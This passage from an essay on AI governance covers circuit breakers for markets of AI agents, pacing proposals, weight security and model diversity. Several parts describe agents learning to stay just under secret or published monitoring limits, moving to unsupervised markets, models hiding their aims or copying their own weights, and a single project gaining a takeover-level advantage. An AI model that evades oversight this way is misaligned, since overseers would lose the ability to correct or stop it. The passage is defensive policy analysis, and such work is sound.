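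Careful agents may lose business under any of these rules, because safety checks take time and money. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore suggests safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, and perhaps a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, like the taxes economists have proposed to calm currency trading. This is one way to reduce the competitive pressure that worries Critch, who points out that researchers still have to work out how much is tolerable in any given industry.

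### Circuit breakers and the markets without them

A circuit breaker for agents must measure something that rises before a disaster. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group acquiring an unusual share of resources, and a burst of newly invented tools. When a measure passes its limit, the market's software responds automatically. A mild response makes transactions more expensive or limits how often particular agents can act, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity. People then investigate, and full trading resumes once they have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

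Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop its work, because it may have handed tasks to other agents. The market therefore needs a record of who delegated what to whom, so that overseers can stop the whole chain.

A rate limit slows a cascade without necessarily making it smaller. In the earlier example of cancelled orders, making every DAO wait an hour before reacting would stretch the cascade from 38 minutes to 38 hours, giving people time to step in. To end the cascade without their help, a safeguard would have to block more than a sixth of the further cancellations, bringing the average per DAO from 1.2 to below 1.

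Agents could also learn to stay just under a published limit. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping some of the measures secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. Honest companies might object to a rule they cannot see.

A more serious problem is that agents can move to a market with no circuit breaker. Unlike the E-mini contracts of 2010, DAOs could trade almost anywhere, and some countries might loosen their rules to attract them.

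Suppose a supervised market halves the number of further failures that each failing DAO causes, from 1.2 to 0.6, and that a share u of all DAOs trades elsewhere. If failures spread at random across both markets, the average is

0.6(1 − u) + 1.2u = 0.6 + 0.6u

which stays below 1 until two thirds of the DAOs have left. But DAOs that left for a faster market would probably trade mostly with one another. The average among them would then stay close to 1.2, and a cascade could grow there even if they were only a tenth of the total. This is why *Distributional AGI Safety* wants international standards that leave no safe haven for dangerous agents.

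Circuit breakers are better suited to sudden failures than to the flash economy, because most of it would look like healthy growth. A limit on any one group's resources might stop the housing DAO in month seven. A year later, its robot farms would probably count as essential, so a pause on non-essential activity would leave them running.

### Testing and guarding a single system

Testing one AI system in a laboratory is far easier than testing an economy, but it reveals little about how groups of systems behave. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical crisis in July 2028 that begins with a minor bug at a large internet provider. Agents move their companies' work to other cloud providers, where more agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at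 the power utilities impose blackouts. Every agent does what its owner intended, so each might have passed a safety test. The article suggests that developers also test how different models behave together and publish the results.

With a single system, a test before public release comes too late if the system has already gone through an intelligence explosion inside the laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes US laws that would apply earlier. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a leading model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would run their own tests, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

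These measures might still miss a system that hides its aims. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises two other objections to letting a company proceed whenever it can convince auditors that its model is safe. First, a company that plans to stop just short of danger may find stopping harder than expected, even if it knows exactly where the danger begins. Second, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve models on confused grounds.

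Laboratories also need to guard a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Good security stops thieves from copying the model and could stop the model from copying itself. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei wants auditors to test this security with simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own code to improve security, and plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. These measures would not affect a flash economy that began with free software.

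### The pacing proposals of 2026

Other proposals try to slow self-improvement directly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that AI company employees signed after the attack on Hugging Face, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Amodei also signed the letter.

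The signers turned to governments because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This closely resembles the competitive pressure in Critch's stories, although they were worried about runaway progress in AI research. Competition among many companies could produce a single system that ends the competition.

The letter did not choose a method. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains that pacing means choosing how fast AI develops, whereas a pause stops its development. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice.

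Amodei mainly suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, but rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

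Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI's leaders say they have also delayed their next flagship model.

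Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead, but the training delay hardly postpones dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of that postponement as only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the training delay.

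The waiting periods would do more. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies observed it throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

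The later milestone moves further because the waits add up. In the earlier model of software progress, suppose r is 2 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Each doubling produces a new AI model, which is used for research only after a wait, while older models continue the work.

| Waiting period | Months to reach 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
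| 14 days | 10.5 | 17.8 | 21.9 |
| 2.5 months | 11.5 | 21.9 | 29.5 |

A two-and-a-half-month wait sets the laboratory back about one month over the first two doublings, but nearly ten months over the first ten. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is when governments most need the time. Even so, a thousandfold improvement in two and a half years might be too fast for them.

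A company could evade the rule by doing forbidden research on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants companies to report how they use all their computing power and outside auditors to check the reports. The reports would also make it possible to cap the share that goes to research on new capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap, which slows progress immediately, with a waiting period, which has more lasting benefits.

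These rules would be much harder to apply to a flash economy that had already begun. Inspectors can find a handful of companies with enormous data centres, but Critch's DAOs rent computers from many companies and run dozens of small research programmes. Pacing would help mainly before the flash economy starts, by delaying the software that makes such capable DAOs possible.

### Measures that help with both

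In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists three things people need to do to develop advanced AI safely: make progress on safety, judge how dangerous each new capability is, and hold capabilities back when necessary. All three would help against both failures, but a small amount of restraint could replace one failure with the other.

In the earlier example, slowing a three-month takeoff to a year would let rivals keep up but still leave governments too little time to prevent a flash economy. Only a takeoff of more than 18 months would give governments a good chance of preventing both a singleton and a flash economy. If the slowdown also slowed copying, the singleton might remain the greater danger for longer.

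Incident reporting has fewer drawbacks. Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and praises the US government's steps towards an incident hotline with China. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes shared databases of incidents and weaknesses for whole markets, but would keep them from attackers by limiting access to approved overseers and monitoring systems. Reports could reveal early, clumsy attempts at deception in a laboratory and help investigators connect scattered evidence in a market.

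Liability could encourage companies to prevent incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that obeying safety laws should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. For groups of agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests borrowing from corporate law, which can hold a whole company responsible when no single employee is. Neither kind of liability would deter a system that expected no court could reach it.

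Better alignment reduces both dangers as well, though researchers disagree about how much it would help when many owners want different things.

### One project or many?

Concentrating advanced AI development in one closely supervised project would remove much of the pressure to race. The project could wait for test results without losing customers, a government could inspect all of it, and nobody outside it would have advanced AI software to give away. But it would need a large enough lead to go slowly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI improves, this computing power can increasingly do the work of extra researchers and other workers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing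 US companies might also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

A project with no close rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If its AI had hidden aims, or its managers wanted to seize power, nobody else would have systems strong enough to resist. Releasing powerful models widely makes this less likely. Rivals can catch up, independent researchers can look for faults, and victims of an attack can defend themselves with their own AI, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to help. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The drawback of wide release, which is how CoinMart starts the flash economy, is that nobody can recall the software or make every user obey a waiting period.

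Anthropic's own policies involve the same conflict. Pausing general releases keeps dangerous abilities from thousands of users, but it could widen Anthropic's lead if the company kept using the unreleased models to build better ones. A 14-day wait would reduce that lead only slightly. Stronger security for model weights also makes it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing them.

Amodei says a leading company can do more to persuade others to copy its safety practices, but acknowledges that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy the leader's racing as well as its safety practices, and thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate.

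Rules for a market of agents could lead to a singleton too. Somebody has to run the registry, operate the circuit breakers and expel agents that break the rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture these controls and use them as a weapon. It recommends several independent overseers and limits on how much power and computing any group of agents can hold. These precautions make capture harder, but also make it harder to order an immediate halt.

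### Should everyone use the same model?

If most agents run on one model, a single fault can make them fail together. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents built on the same model does not dilute this risk. It may even attract attackers, since one successful method could work on every agent. Separating agents into groups makes it harder for a fault to spread, but a compromised agent might still persuade agents in other groups to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting dependence on any single model before a crisis. They also expect companies to spend too little on prevention if left to themselves, because much of the benefit goes to others.

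Using many models increases the chance that at least one is dangerous. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous hidden fault. If everyone uses the same model, the chance that every agent is faulty is 1 percent. With ten equally popular, independently built models, the chance that half or more are faulty is only about one in 40 million, but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 9.6 percent.

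Using a variety of models is much safer than using one if a disaster requires most agents to fail together, but more dangerous if one faulty system is enough. Suppose a faulty model is certain to cause a catastrophe when everyone uses it. Using ten models is then safer only if a faulty one has less than about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe when the other nine are sound. The others could probably contain it in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one, the faulty model might be the first to improve itself and within weeks be too far ahead to contain.

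These figures probably exaggerate the difference in both directions. If developers copy one another's training methods, as Hubinger expects, ten models may well share the same hidden fault. Safety researchers could also test one model more thoroughly than each of ten.

### Slower AI or slower markets?

If the speed of a catastrophe comes mainly from a jump in capability, slowing AI research helps against both the flash economy and the singleton. A government that could adopt only one measure should probably limit the use of AI models to build their successors, and enforce that limit on every company that might make the jump. Circuit breakers would be a poor substitute, because market rules would not stop DAOs for long if the DAOs could outwit and outbuild governments.

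Slowing AI research does much less if the speed comes from agents interacting. The imagined crisis of 2028 requires only agents that react faster than people and depend on the same few services, not an intelligence explosion. A ban on more capable models would leave those agents running. It might also give companies more years to become dependent on one another's software, which would make a later shock spread further. The useful measures would be rate limits, variety among suppliers, and ways to keep hospitals and power stations working while agents are switched off.

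A patchwork AGI would require safeguards of both kinds. Slower progress on individual models would limit what its specialists could do, but a waiting period for new models would not cover a new orchestrator written for models that had already passed every test and waited the full 90 days. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes quarantining a group of agents, or limiting its resources, if its abilities suddenly jump. This would work only if overseers found the group before it finished its first important job.
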